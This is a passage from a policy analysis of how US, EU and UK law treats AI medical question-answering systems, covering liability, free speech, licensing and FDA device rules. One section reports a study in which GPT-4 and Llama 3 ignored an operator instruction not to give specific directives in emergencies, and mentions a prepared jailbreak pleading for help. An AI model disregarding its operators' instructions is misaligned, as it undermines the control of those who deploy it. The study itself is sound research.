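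A common argument against special rules is that doctors make mistakes too. In *Overcoming Paternalistic Barriers to Personalized Medicine in the AI Age*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to what it calls "robophobia", holding machines to a radically different standard from people. Marty Makary made a similar point as FDA commissioner in January 2026, when he said the agency would not shut down a product like ChatGPT over one inaccurate result (Fox Business, *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*). Scale can also benefit patients, because a developer can correct an error for every user at once, which is impossible with doctors. But somebody has to notice the error first, and false reassurance given to someone at home leaves little trace. Scale is therefore a better argument for monitoring these systems than for approving them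 in advance.

The third argument is that developers don't pay for all the harm they cause. If a patient bleeds after bad advice, the patient suffers and an insurer or the state pays the hospital. Athni, a correspondent for the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, reports that medical chatbots increasingly imitate licensed clinicians while disclaiming clinicians' legal responsibilities. New York state senator Kristen Gonzalez wants to hold chatbots to the same standard as people. In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (2026), she points out that a person who makes someone ill while posing as a doctor commits a crime.

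Developers already face some liability. Tone cites a count of nearly 100 cases against them, including one from a Florida pastor who blames a blood clot in the lung on ChatGPT's advice. The R Street Institute predicts that if firms had to pay for every harmful decision, they would stop answering. This prediction has some merit, because a firm that pays for all of the harm and earns little of the benefit will refuse too many questions. A company whose chatbot sends a stroke patient to hospital in time earns a subscription fee at most, but it may owe millions if the chatbot tells the patient to lie down.

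### The case against rules

Corbin Barthold, in TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), argues that restrictions would hurt the poorest most, since AI may be the only medical advice they can get. The R Street Institute adds that Americans spend over two hours to get 20 minutes with a doctor. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*, written by clinical safety researchers, also calls patients' access to care "abysmal" and is cautiously enthusiastic about the new tools, but warns that medicine is unprepared for systems that act on their own.

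But people who have no doctor to ask also have no doctor to catch an AI system's mistakes, so Martin and Peile's point about false all-clears applies to the same people Barthold wants to help. Access to these systems is valuable only if the answers lead to better decisions than people would make without them.

Opponents of regulation also ask why a chatbot should need permission when a search engine or a medical encyclopedia does not. Barthold compares a ban on chatbot advice to forbidding people without a degree to read Wikipedia. The comparison works well for a question such as what warfarin does, but less well when the system knows the patient's medication list and recommends taking the next tablet, which no encyclopedia can do. Tone concedes that chatbots differ from books in this respect and instead compares their advice to a stranger's, for which American courts have also refused to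 impose a duty of care. However, strangers do not normally have a patient's medical records, or claim to be cardiologists, as "AI Doctor" did.

Another objection is that approval takes too long for products that change every few months. Bakul Patel, who works on regulation at Google, and David Blumenthal of Harvard argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026 that device rules are "ill equipped" for generative AI. According to Craven, they think it is infeasible to test every possible interaction before release, and they doubt that such testing could show how a product behaves afterwards.

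Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, writes in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* (2025) that makers of health record software deliberately left out useful analysis because including it would have triggered an FDA review. He would let tools that support doctors go on sale if they meet design and validation criteria, and would check their value in use. *Health AI Exposes Regulatory Rot at the FDA*, from the libertarian group Free the People, argues that makers of public chatbots face the same perverse incentive, because a company may sell a general assistant freely but takes a legal risk if it improves that assistant for diagnosis.

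These are good objections to a slow review of every version, but weaker objections to oversight in general, because a product that changes every few months can get worse with any update.

### Free speech in the United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech. When a law restricts speech because of its content, courts usually apply "strict scrutiny", a test that few laws pass. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts as little speech as possible.

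Barthold mainly criticises Gonzalez's New York bill, S7263. According to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, the bill would let users sue the company that runs a chatbot over "substantive" advice that only a licensed professional may give. A disclaimer would be no defence, and firms that only supply the underlying model would be exempt. This wording covers more than the impersonation that Gonzalez says the bill targets, and Barthold reasonably fears that it would also deter companies from letting chatbots survey treatment options or suggest questions for a doctor. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that the bill has been in a Senate committee since June 2026.

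The Supreme Court strengthened the speech argument on 31 March 2026. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (text on FindLaw), a counsellor whose therapy consisted only of talking challenged Colorado's ban on "conversion therapy", which aims to change a young person's sexual orientation or gender identity. The Court ruled 8–1 that the ban, applied to her, discriminated by viewpoint, and that professionals' speech gets no weaker protection than anyone else's. Den Haese explains in *The First Amendment in Therapy* that the justices told the lower courts to judge the law by the stricter standard rather than finally striking it down themselves. The legal scholar Erwin Chemerinsky, writing for SCOTUSblog, asks whether a state could still forbid therapists from advising patients to kill themselves.

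Justice Elena Kagan, who joined the majority, gave the best answer to the speech objection. In her separate opinion, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Kagan's Arguments for "Relax[ing] Our Guard* (2026), she observes that medical care nearly always involves speech, so rules about care often restrict speech too. She suggests that courts might review such a rule less strictly if it takes no side in a debate and poses no real risk of "official suppression of ideas". Only one other justice signed the opinion, and it leaves the question open. But a rule against telling warfarin patients that clarithromycin needs no precautions looks much more like the kind of rule she describes than like Colorado's ban.

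Courts have also not resolved whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, argues that much of it does, but notes that the first court to face the question declined to answer it and the case then settled. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports both sides' views of that ruling. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology fears that without First Amendment protection, governments could dictate which viewpoints chatbots may express. The founder of the Social Media Victims Law Center argues that chatbot output does not communicate any person's thoughts.

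Even if the output is speech, some rules would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. Lyons accepts in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* (2026) that courts and regulators keep meaningful tools. In its own paper, TechFreedom would allow laws against falsely claiming to hold a licence and deceptively advising people not to see a doctor, and perhaps a law requiring a statement of the advice's limits. The First Amendment therefore threatens bans on medical answers far more than rules about honesty. It does not bind the European Union or the United Kingdom.

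### What a year's delay costs or saves

An illustrative calculation, with invented numbers, shows what the arguments about access and delay depend on. Suppose that one million people a year develop a symptom and must decide whether to seek care. Without the system, a share u of them decides wrongly, by staying at home with something dangerous or rushing to hospital with something trivial. With the system, a share s decides wrongly. If a regulator delays the system by a year, the number of wrong decisions that year rises by

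1,000,000 × (u − s).

If u is 30% and s is 25%, the delay causes 50,000 extra wrong decisions. If s is 35% instead, the delay prevents 50,000 wrong decisions.

A system's error rate is meaningful only when compared with how its users would decide without it. In the first case, 300,000 people would have decided wrongly without the system, so a critic who wants to keep it off the market because of 250,000 wrong decisions overlooks the improvement. In the second case, a company is mistaken to boast that 65% of its users decide correctly, since 70% would have done so anyway.

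Users also differ in what they would do without the system. Suppose that 600,000 of the million have no doctor to ask, and 40% of them decide wrongly on their own. The other 400,000 would call a doctor, and 10% of them decide wrongly. That makes 280,000 wrong decisions if the system is delayed. If everyone uses a system with a 25% error rate, the total falls to 250,000, because people without a doctor make 90,000 fewer wrong decisions and people with one make 60,000 more. If only people without a doctor used the system and the rest kept calling theirs, the total would fall further, to 190,000.

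Delay may also improve the product. If u is again 30% and a year of testing would lower s from 25% to 20%, the delay causes 50,000 extra wrong decisions in the first year and prevents 50,000 in each later year, so the benefit offsets the harm after one year on the market. This holds only if the company would not have found the same improvement after release. When companies replace their models every few months, the benefit of testing one version may not last long enough to make up for the delay.

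The formula counts an unnecessary appointment and a missed heart attack as one wrong decision each. A system that prevented 60,000 unnecessary visits and added 10,000 missed emergencies would reduce the number of wrong decisions by 50,000 but might still kill people. A regulator would have to weight the errors by severity.

Few measured values of u and s exist, and the Oxford experiment came closest to providing them. Its chatbot users and control group did about equally well at choosing what to do, so u − s was close to zero, and delaying those models would have made little difference either way. The result may not hold for current models.

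### Device approval, licensing, hospital governance and liability

Device approval requires a company to support its claims for a defined use before sale, and it works best when the task is narrow. *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* tested general-purpose models on one such task and found that they fell short of the FDA's standards for devices that screen without a doctor. A regulator applying those standards could have barred the models from that use. Approval is much less useful against harmful answers to questions that no tester thought of, or updates that make a good product worse. It also does not cover a general chatbot whose maker successfully denies any medical purpose. Even a cleared product may not help patients, since Stanford Medicine (2025), describing an expert report in *JAMA*, notes that the FDA does not always require proof of better outcomes.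 Approval requirements also work only if someone enforces them. Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert judged that "AI Doctor" legally counted as a medical device, yet it reached millions of phones without approval.

Several academics propose licensing these systems roughly as states license doctors. The most detailed plan, *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), by Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel in *JAMA*, covers systems that make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. Bergman told Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that a system would first have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam and on any relevant specialty exams. It would then work in a clinic under supervision, with clinicians reviewing its cases, as a trainee doctor does.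 If it performed well, it would get a one- or two-year licence for particular tasks in that setting, such as taking histories and recommending next steps but not prescribing. A new federal office, funded by fees from developers, would run the scheme, and its certification would bind the states.

Eric Bressman and colleagues made a similar proposal in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2025. Under their proposal, summarised in a Penn LDI table, a board could put a system on probation, require changes or revoke its licence, and would publish a list of disciplined models. Patel and Blumenthal also want exams, supervised practice and periodic recertification, perhaps under a joint public and private board. They call this an oversight mechanism, not a regulatory scheme, but most companies would see a board that can withdraw certification as a regulator. *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI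 medical devices* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) reports that the FDA took up the "board exam" idea in August 2026.

The exam is the weakest part of these plans, since leading models would pass it easily and the Oxford results give little reason to trust a pass. The supervised period is more promising because it could expose problems that exams miss, such as a system that never asks which other drugs a patient takes. But clinicians would have to review the cases, and Rariy warns that they are too stretched to audit every output. Unlike a doctor, a product may be running on a different model a few months after passing the exam, so an annual retest would come too late. A licence tied to one clinic also doesn't protect someone who asks a general chatbot at home.

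Licensing can also be lenient. Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would create a licensing board but require a two-thirds vote for any rule that restricts what AI may do or limits entry to the market. Global Relay's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions* reports that AI health companies are themselves lobbying for a national licence because they find state-by-state approval too slow. How much a licence protects patients depends on who writes the test and who can revoke the licence.

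Hospitals can also govern the tools they buy. A committee can test a product on the hospital's own patients, limit its use and switch it off. Bergman considers local testing essential and cites the Epic Sepsis Model, software meant to warn of a dangerous reaction to infection, as proof that a vendor's good results may not carry over to another hospital. Local testing could catch a record assistant that misreads the hospital's medication list, an error a national test might miss. But former FDA commissioner Robert Califf warned in the *JAMA* report that no US health system can yet validate an algorithm once it is in use. If Califf is right, hospitals cannot yet do everything that self-governance requires. Hospital governance also doesn't cover the public chatbots that most people use.

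Under liability alone, companies could release what they like but would have to pay for the injuries they cause. This approach needs no advance list of dangerous questions and can cover any product, whatever its maker says it is for. It also fits US speech law better than licensing does, as Notice & Comment's *Chiles v. Salazar* observes, because a claimant must prove a specific injury. But that requirement limits what liability can prevent. A patient told to wait two days before seeing a doctor must show that going sooner would have changed the outcome. Juries may also decide similar cases differently, and small harms spread over millions of users will rarely reach a court. Courts also won't hear from people who would have decided wrongly without the system, so rulings can push developers towards refusing questions even where the answers do more good than harm.

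## Which systems count as medical devices in the United States

Two provisions of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act determine whether a medical question-answering system is a device in the United States. Under section 201(h), AI is a device if its maker intends it for the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). Section 520(o), which Congress added in the Cures Act, excludes five kinds of software. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an FDA presentation (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), lists them: software for running a health facility, encouraging a healthy lifestyle, keeping patient records, storing or displaying data, and supporting clinical decisions.

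The last of these, section 520(o)(1)(E), matters most for medical answers. Software must meet all four of its conditions. The law applies them to each function of a product separately, so a single program can contain one function that is a device and another that isn't.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the statute's conditions. The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. The guidance does not bind companies, which may argue that the statute means something else.

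### The four conditions

The first condition rules out software that acquires, processes or analyses a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern such as the trace from a heart monitor. The FDA interprets this broadly and treats an ordinary photograph as a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose. A chatbot that examines a phone picture of a rash therefore does not meet the condition, even if a dermatologist uploaded the picture. Software can still meet the condition if it uses a radiologist's written report, but not if it analyses the scan itself.

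Repeated measurements are harder to classify. A single blood glucose result is ordinary information, while the stream from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. The FDA accepts that the two lie on a continuum, and its examples don't make the boundary obvious. Software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood panel can fall outside the device definition, but software that estimates the size of a heart attack from a series of troponin results over 24 hours cannot. Software that interprets a clinic's occasional INR results would probably fall outside the definition too.

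Under the second condition, the software must work with medical information. This includes a patient's symptoms, test results and discharge summary, as well as guidelines, textbooks, drug labels and published studies. The FDA expects someone to have independently verified reference material as accurate and complete. A system that retrieves the current clarithromycin label can easily meet this expectation. The guidance never mentions language models, and it doesn't settle whether a model meets the condition if it answers from its training text, which may include forum posts as well as textbooks. One of its examples suggests that such a model may not, because software stays a device if it bases a specific diagnosis on information that nobody can trace to well-understood and accepted sources.

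The third condition is that the software must support or advise a health professional, such as a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, without replacing or directing that person's judgment. It can offer a list of options, even a ranked one, but not a specific instruction. For example, "Consider another antibiotic, or clarithromycin with an early INR test" would meet the condition, but "prescribe amoxicillin" would not.

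The fourth condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation and so need not rely mainly on the software. The FDA recommends that the maker state the intended users and patients, list the information the software needs, and describe in plain language how it works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in validation studies. With each answer, the software should show the relevant facts about the patient and any that are missing. The maker may use another method if it achieves the same result.

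A list of references alone does not satisfy this requirement. In one of the FDA's examples, software ranks depression treatments by analysing a database of clinical studies. It still counts as a device because the doctor can't open the full study reports or see which studies best matched the patient. Language models add a further difficulty because the explanation a model generates may not reflect how it produced its answer.

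Software that supports urgent decisions also fails the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. The FDA bases this on automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, which the agency says increases under time pressure.

A product that meets all four conditions can still be regulated as a medical device. The exemption never covers software in the law's highest risk class. The health secretary can also end the exemption for a particular function, after notice and a comment period, by finding that the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The government could therefore act against a dangerous tool for doctors without a new law from Congress.

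### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA issued its previous guidance in 2022. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, argued that it imposed conditions with no clear basis in the statute. One of these conditions was that software had to give more than one recommendation, so a program could be exempt if it offered two antibiotics but not if it offered only the right one.

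The FDA still holds that software that makes a single specific recommendation fails the third condition. But if only one option is clinically appropriate, and the software meets every other condition, the agency now intends to use enforcement discretion, which means not enforcing the requirements that legally apply. The software remains a device, and the agency could change this policy by issuing new guidance.

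The FDA illustrates the policy with pairs of nearly identical products:

| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA still regulates |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event | Predicts the risk over the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a specific antibiotic from symptoms and history | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Assigns a patient with chronic back pain to a course of care | Does the same for acute back pain after an injury |
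| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery from near real-time measurements |

These examples allow more than the rule they illustrate. More than one antibiotic is probably appropriate for a patient with a given history, and a risk score isn't a treatment option. According to the National Law Review, the guidance doesn't specify how the FDA will decide whether a recommendation was the only appropriate one. The maker of a narrow product might settle this in advance with a panel of specialists, but the maker of a system that answers any question cannot, because the number of acceptable options changes with every patient.

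The second change, which Faruq and Deoras confirm, is that the FDA no longer treats support for a time-critical decision as a reason to fail the third condition, though it still considers urgency under the fourth. The correction of 29 January deleted two leftover references to the old reading, but several examples still cite both conditions. For most products the outcome is the same. An alarm for sepsis or stroke remains a device. Enforcement discretion requires software to meet the fourth condition, so software that makes urgent recommendations can't benefit from the new policy either.

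Lawyers disagree about how much the FDA's updates change. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls them incremental. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider them more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA made them without seeking public comment first. The change is large for companies whose software gives doctors one answer to a non-urgent question, but it does not help companies whose software advises patients.

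### Software for patients

The third condition refers to a health care professional, so software that advises patients or their relatives cannot use the exemption, however accurate or well sourced its advice is. The FDA states that functions giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meet the definition of a device. The exemption is limited to software for professionals because it relies on an expert to catch the software's mistakes.

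Some patient software goes unregulated for other reasons. Under its long-standing policy on mobile medical apps, the FDA exercises enforcement discretion over apps that turn a checklist of common symptoms into possible conditions and advice on when to see a doctor. The Cures Act also excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle, if it is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease.

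In addition to that exclusion, the FDA has a policy of leaving low-risk wellness products alone. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* (2026) reports that the agency revised this policy on the same day in January but kept its basic approach. Dexcom relies on this kind of distinction. According to MedTech Dive, the company added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 to give users personal wellness recommendations, and said the feature needed no FDA submission.

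A product can lose this protection because of its claims or functions. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* lists references to disease and apparent support for clinical decisions among the features that can prompt FDA oversight. A chatbot that suggests a walk after dinner is giving wellness advice, but one that tells a patient whether to take clarithromycin with warfarin is advising on drug treatment.

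A company can also disclaim any medical purpose for its product, in which case section 201(h) does not apply and the product needs no exemption. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital* finds such disclaimers in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms and notes that they leave users to evaluate the answers themselves.

A disclaimer doesn't settle whether a system is a medical device. Under 21 CFR 801.4, the FDA looks to the maker's "objective intent", which advertising, design and known use can reveal. A scalpel sold to surgeons, for example, could still be a medical device even if its label called it a letter opener.

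### The warfarin question, asked by a doctor and by a patient

Suppose a doctor types into a reference tool, "Can I give clarithromycin to a patient on warfarin?" The question is plain text, so the tool meets the first condition. It meets the second if it answers from the current drug label. It also meets the third, because the FDA gives drug interaction warnings as an example of exempt software, including a program in which a professional enters several drug names and reads about known interactions. For such tools, the agency recommends displaying the source prominently and linking to an up-to-date version, such as the one on DailyMed, the US government's library of drug labels. The warning is exempt if the tool also explains its method and limits, as the fourth condition requires.

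The doctor might next ask what to prescribe instead. If the tool lists several antibiotics with their effects on the INR, it stays within the exemption. If it names only one, it fails the third condition, and enforcement discretion applies only if nothing else would be appropriate. Most such patients have alternatives, including clarithromycin itself with an early INR test. Read literally, the guidance therefore makes a tool that names one antibiotic a device open to enforcement, even if that antibiotic is the best choice.

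Now suppose the patient has already taken both drugs and is vomiting blood, and the doctor asks how to reverse the warfarin. The answer supports an urgent decision, so it fails the fourth condition. The FDA gives a similar example of software that estimates whether a patient has been poisoned by the heart drug digoxin and recommends the antidote. It classifies that software as a device.

A patient could type the doctor's first question and get the same answer with the same link, but the exemption would not apply because the patient is not a health professional. The wellness policy doesn't fit either. A company that sold an app specifically to tell patients which drugs they could take with warfarin would be selling a device, though the FDA might choose not to enforce the rules. If the patient asks ChatGPT instead, OpenAI's position is that it never intended the product for treatment decisions.

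In practice, this reverses the purpose of the exemption. Makers of tools for doctors, who can check the answers, have a legal reason to show their tools' sources and limits. But patients usually can't check the answers, and the maker of a product for patients doesn't have to meet any device requirements if its disclaimer is enough to keep the product from counting as a device.

### OpenEvidence

OpenEvidence is close to the kind of product Congress wanted to exempt, since it gives verified clinicians answers with references. An answer that compares treatments for high blood pressure and links to the studies would probably meet the first three conditions.

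The fourth condition depends on how much the company tells its users. The FDA recommends that doctors be able to learn how the system selects studies, how the company validated it and which groups of patients the tests left out. A link to a journal article provides only part of this information. OpenEvidence has more to explain about the version that works with health records, which it announced in December. In one FDA example, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the fourth condition, partly because doctors can't tell which information from the patient's record it used. An assistant connected to health records would have the same defect if it recommended an antibiotic without showing whether it had found warfarin on the medication list.

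Urgent questions are the other difficulty, because emergency physicians also use OpenEvidence and some of their questions can't wait for anyone to read the references. The company could reasonably say that it intends the tool for decisions that leave time for review, but this would be harder to maintain if its records showed doctors regularly asking about patients in cardiac arrest. On this reading, much of what OpenEvidence does is exempt, some of its single recommendations depend on enforcement discretion, and its answers in emergencies look like device functions.

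### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* describes a service that helps people understand test results, prepare for appointments and plan their diet and exercise, but is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

The decision support exemption does not apply because the users are patients. The wellness exclusion covers diet and exercise advice for a healthy person, but not explaining an INR result to someone who takes warfarin, because that test is used to manage the treatment of a disease. For that function, the argument that ChatGPT Health is not a device depends almost entirely on OpenAI's stated intent.

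Martin and Peile reject the statement, arguing that the real intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms and referral to care, and that the FDA should be obliged to intervene. They have a reasonable case under the regulation on objective intent, because OpenAI designed the connection to medical records, advertises help with test results, and publishes figures on how many people bring it health questions. However, explaining a test result is not the same as diagnosing a disease, and telling users to see a doctor is some evidence that the company means what it says.

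The FDA has not tried to enforce device rules against chatbots of this kind, so the question is theoretical for now. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the agency's purview. That describes the FDA's practice, and a court could still read the statute differently.

### UpDoc

UpDoc, by contrast, sought FDA clearance for its app, which helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin and lets them talk to it by voice or text. The app was almost certainly a device, since the guidance lists software that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose as one. The agency cleared it on 23 December 2025 under the number K253281. According to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), the company did not announce until June 2026 that the product used language models that speak directly to patients, and it presented the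 product as the first of its kind to be cleared.

According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, a clinician first sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The clinician also sets instructions for non-emergency low or high blood sugar. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals and symptoms, and the software computes the next instruction from the clinician's plan, so the language model does not choose the dose.

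Suppose the plan starts at 10 units and adds 2 units every three days while the average morning reading is above target, up to a limit of 40. If the patient reports three high readings, fixed code calculates a next dose of 12 units, and asking the same question again should not produce a different dose. The language model handles the conversation, as Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains.

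This design made the clearance fairly conventional. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* entry lists the product as a drug dose calculator, which falls in the middle of the law's three risk classes. UpDoc used the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, in this case an insulin system called d-Nav. The FDA reviewed software documentation and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely, but it lists no clinical studies. It also accepted a predetermined change control plan, which lets UpDoc make certain changes, such as adding languages or types of insulin, without a new application. Every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose.

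A fixed calculation doesn't remove every risk from the conversation. If the language model mistook a spoken reading of 115 for 150, the code would calculate a dose from the wrong number. The patient might also ask about something outside the plan, such as whether a new antibiotic is safe. The FDA mentions a "Conversation Service" in its public summary but never a language model, so an outsider cannot tell how closely the agency examined these risks.

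The FDA may not regard UpDoc as a generative AI device. After the August discussion paper, a health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none enabled by generative AI. That conflicts with UpDoc's announcement, unless the agency considers the calculator to be the device and the language model only an interface to it. UpDoc shows that a company can get a language model to patients under the existing rules if something else makes the medical decision. It is much weaker evidence that the FDA would clear a system whose language model writes the advice.

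### Telling a chatbot not to act like a device

If software's exemption depends partly on the form of its answers, a company might try to qualify by instructing its model to stay within the permitted form. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested such instructions on 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama 3. They told each model that it was a decision support tool in a doctor's office, that the FDA had not authorised it, and that it must not give specific directives, especially in an emergency. They then asked for advice about preventive care, and after that about one of five emergencies: cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, stroke or opioid overdose. They ran each scenario five times, giving 25 emergency responses per model.

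Both models followed the instruction on preventive care, although Llama 3 sometimes began a forbidden answer and then replaced it with a refusal. In the emergencies, GPT-4 gave a specific diagnosis or treatment in all 25 responses despite the instruction, and Llama 3 did so in 52% of its responses. Adding 48 examples from the FDA's guidance did not change the overall rates. The researchers had also prepared a jailbreak, a message meant to get around the instruction, in which the user, an inexperienced intern, pleads for help. It was mostly unnecessary because the models had usually broken the rule already.

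Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate, but their own list of recommendations includes Llama 3 advising aspirin for a stroke, where it can worsen a bleed, and for an opioid overdose, where it is useless. Much of the other advice was sound, such as calling emergency services or giving the opioid antidote naloxone. Some of it, such as giving intravenous antibiotics, was suitable only for a trained clinician.

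The team tested only two models, both now old, and used the 2022 guidance. The January revision would not change the result for the emergency answers, however, because enforcement discretion does not extend to urgent decisions. Newer models may follow such an instruction more faithfully, but that would not necessarily be an improvement. A chatbot that declined to recommend naloxone to someone with an unconscious friend would comply better with the exemption, but the friend would be more likely to die. The study is better evidence that the legal categories fit these systems poorly than that the models performed badly.

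It also doesn't show that either model was legally a device. Under the statute, that depends on what the makers intended, and the researchers deliberately measured what the models did regardless of intent.

### Whether intended use or behaviour should decide

Several commentators would give more weight to what a system does. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (2025), an article in *npj Digital Medicine*, argues that language models that provide therapy-like functions should count as medical devices. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. The argument is strong because the warfarin patient faces the same danger from a wrong answer whatever the terms of service contain, and because makers can choose which rules apply if their own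 description of a system decides whether it is a device.

But behaviour alone is a poor test for a general-purpose system. Almost any capable chatbot will discuss a drug interaction if asked, so this test would make almost all of them medical devices, including those sold for writing code. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review of AI-generated health information for patients, considers it likely that existing language models do not meet the rules for medical devices. A sudden switch to a behavioural test could therefore force companies to block medical questions altogether.

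A company also needs to know before release whether its product is a device. This is hard to determine for a language model, which may list three options in one conversation and tell the user what to do in the next. Weissman and colleagues see a related problem with approval, because the FDA authorises devices for specific uses and a language model will answer questions far outside them. They suggest either better methods of confining the model to its approved use or a new kind of authorisation for general decision support. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how best to test the safety of a system with such broad uses.

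Existing law offers a compromise between these positions, and Congress would not have to rewrite the definition of a device. The rule on objective intent lets the FDA find a medical purpose despite a disclaimer, without treating every incidental medical answer as proof of one. Because the statute classifies individual functions, the agency could regulate the part of ChatGPT that interprets a patient's connected medical records and leave the rest unregulated. It would still have to distinguish explaining a record from advising on treatment, and companies would contest where it drew that line.

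The FDA has shown little sign of wanting to go that far. In its discussion paper of 18 August, the FDA (2026) asked how to regulate generative AI in medical devices, which leaves out products that the agency does not treat as devices. Business groups want to keep it that way. In October, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) urged the agency not to use the word "device" for tools outside the statutory definition. On 3 November, Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the FDA had received hundreds of comments and still planned to develop a policy. Until it does, companies have to work from the January guidance.

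## Which systems count as medical devices in the European Union and the United Kingdom

A tool that advises a doctor about a particular patient is normally a medical device in the EU, however clearly it shows its sources. EU law has no equivalent of the US exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since 2021, classifies software by the harm a wrong answer could do. An independent organisation must check the product before sale in every class except the lowest. Under both EU and US law, a product's status depends first on what its maker says it is for, so a general chatbot can fall outside these rules.

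### Intended purpose and the individual patient

Under the MDR, a product's intended purpose is the one the maker gives in its label, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. National regulators and the European Commission explain how to apply the definition of a medical device to software in their guidance MDCG 2019-11, which they revised in June 2025. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, reduce its test to three conditions: the software must do more than store or transmit data, be meant to benefit individual patients, and have a medical purpose. A language model easily meets the first condition because it writes a new answer, whereas a program that only finds and displays the clarithromycin label does not.

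The leading court case concerns intensive care software, sold by Philips France, that warned doctors about contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. The software carried the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules, but France also required national certification for software that helps doctors prescribe. Philips and the trade association Snitem challenged the French rule, and in 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in their favour (case C-329/16). It held that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's own data to detect these prescribing problems, even if it never acts on the patient's body. If a program has several modules, only those with a medical purpose are devices.

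Under the judgment, it matters whether software uses an individual patient's data. A digital textbook that explains how clarithromycin affects warfarin is not a device, because it gives every reader the same information. A system that reads a 78-year-old's medication list and INR results and then warns against the antibiotic almost certainly is one. A system that answers the question "Can I give clarithromycin to a patient on warfarin?" falls between the two, because the question mentions a patient but doesn't distinguish them from any other patient on warfarin. A company could plausibly argue that a tool that answers only such questions is a reference work, but not if the tool also invites doctors to add the patient's age, kidney function and other drugs.

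### Rule 11 and the risk classes

The MDR has four classes of device: I, IIa, IIb and III. The maker of ordinary class I software declares for itself that the product meets the rules. From class IIa upwards, the maker needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has appointed to check devices. The checks become more thorough as the class rises.

Rule 11 sets the class for most medical software. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration.

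Taken literally, the rule sets no threshold for the probability of harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that software wrongly tells 10,000 warfarin patients that clarithromycin needs no precautions, and that 98 of them need hospital treatment for bleeding and 2 die. A decision based on the software's answer could cause death, so the software belongs in class III, the highest class, even though 99% of the patients were unharmed. On this reading, nearly any system that answers questions about prescription drugs would be in class III.

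MDCG 2019-11 softens this result with a table adapted from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). The table classifies software by how serious the patient's condition is and how directly the software's output determines the patient's care.

| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives care | Output informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
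| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

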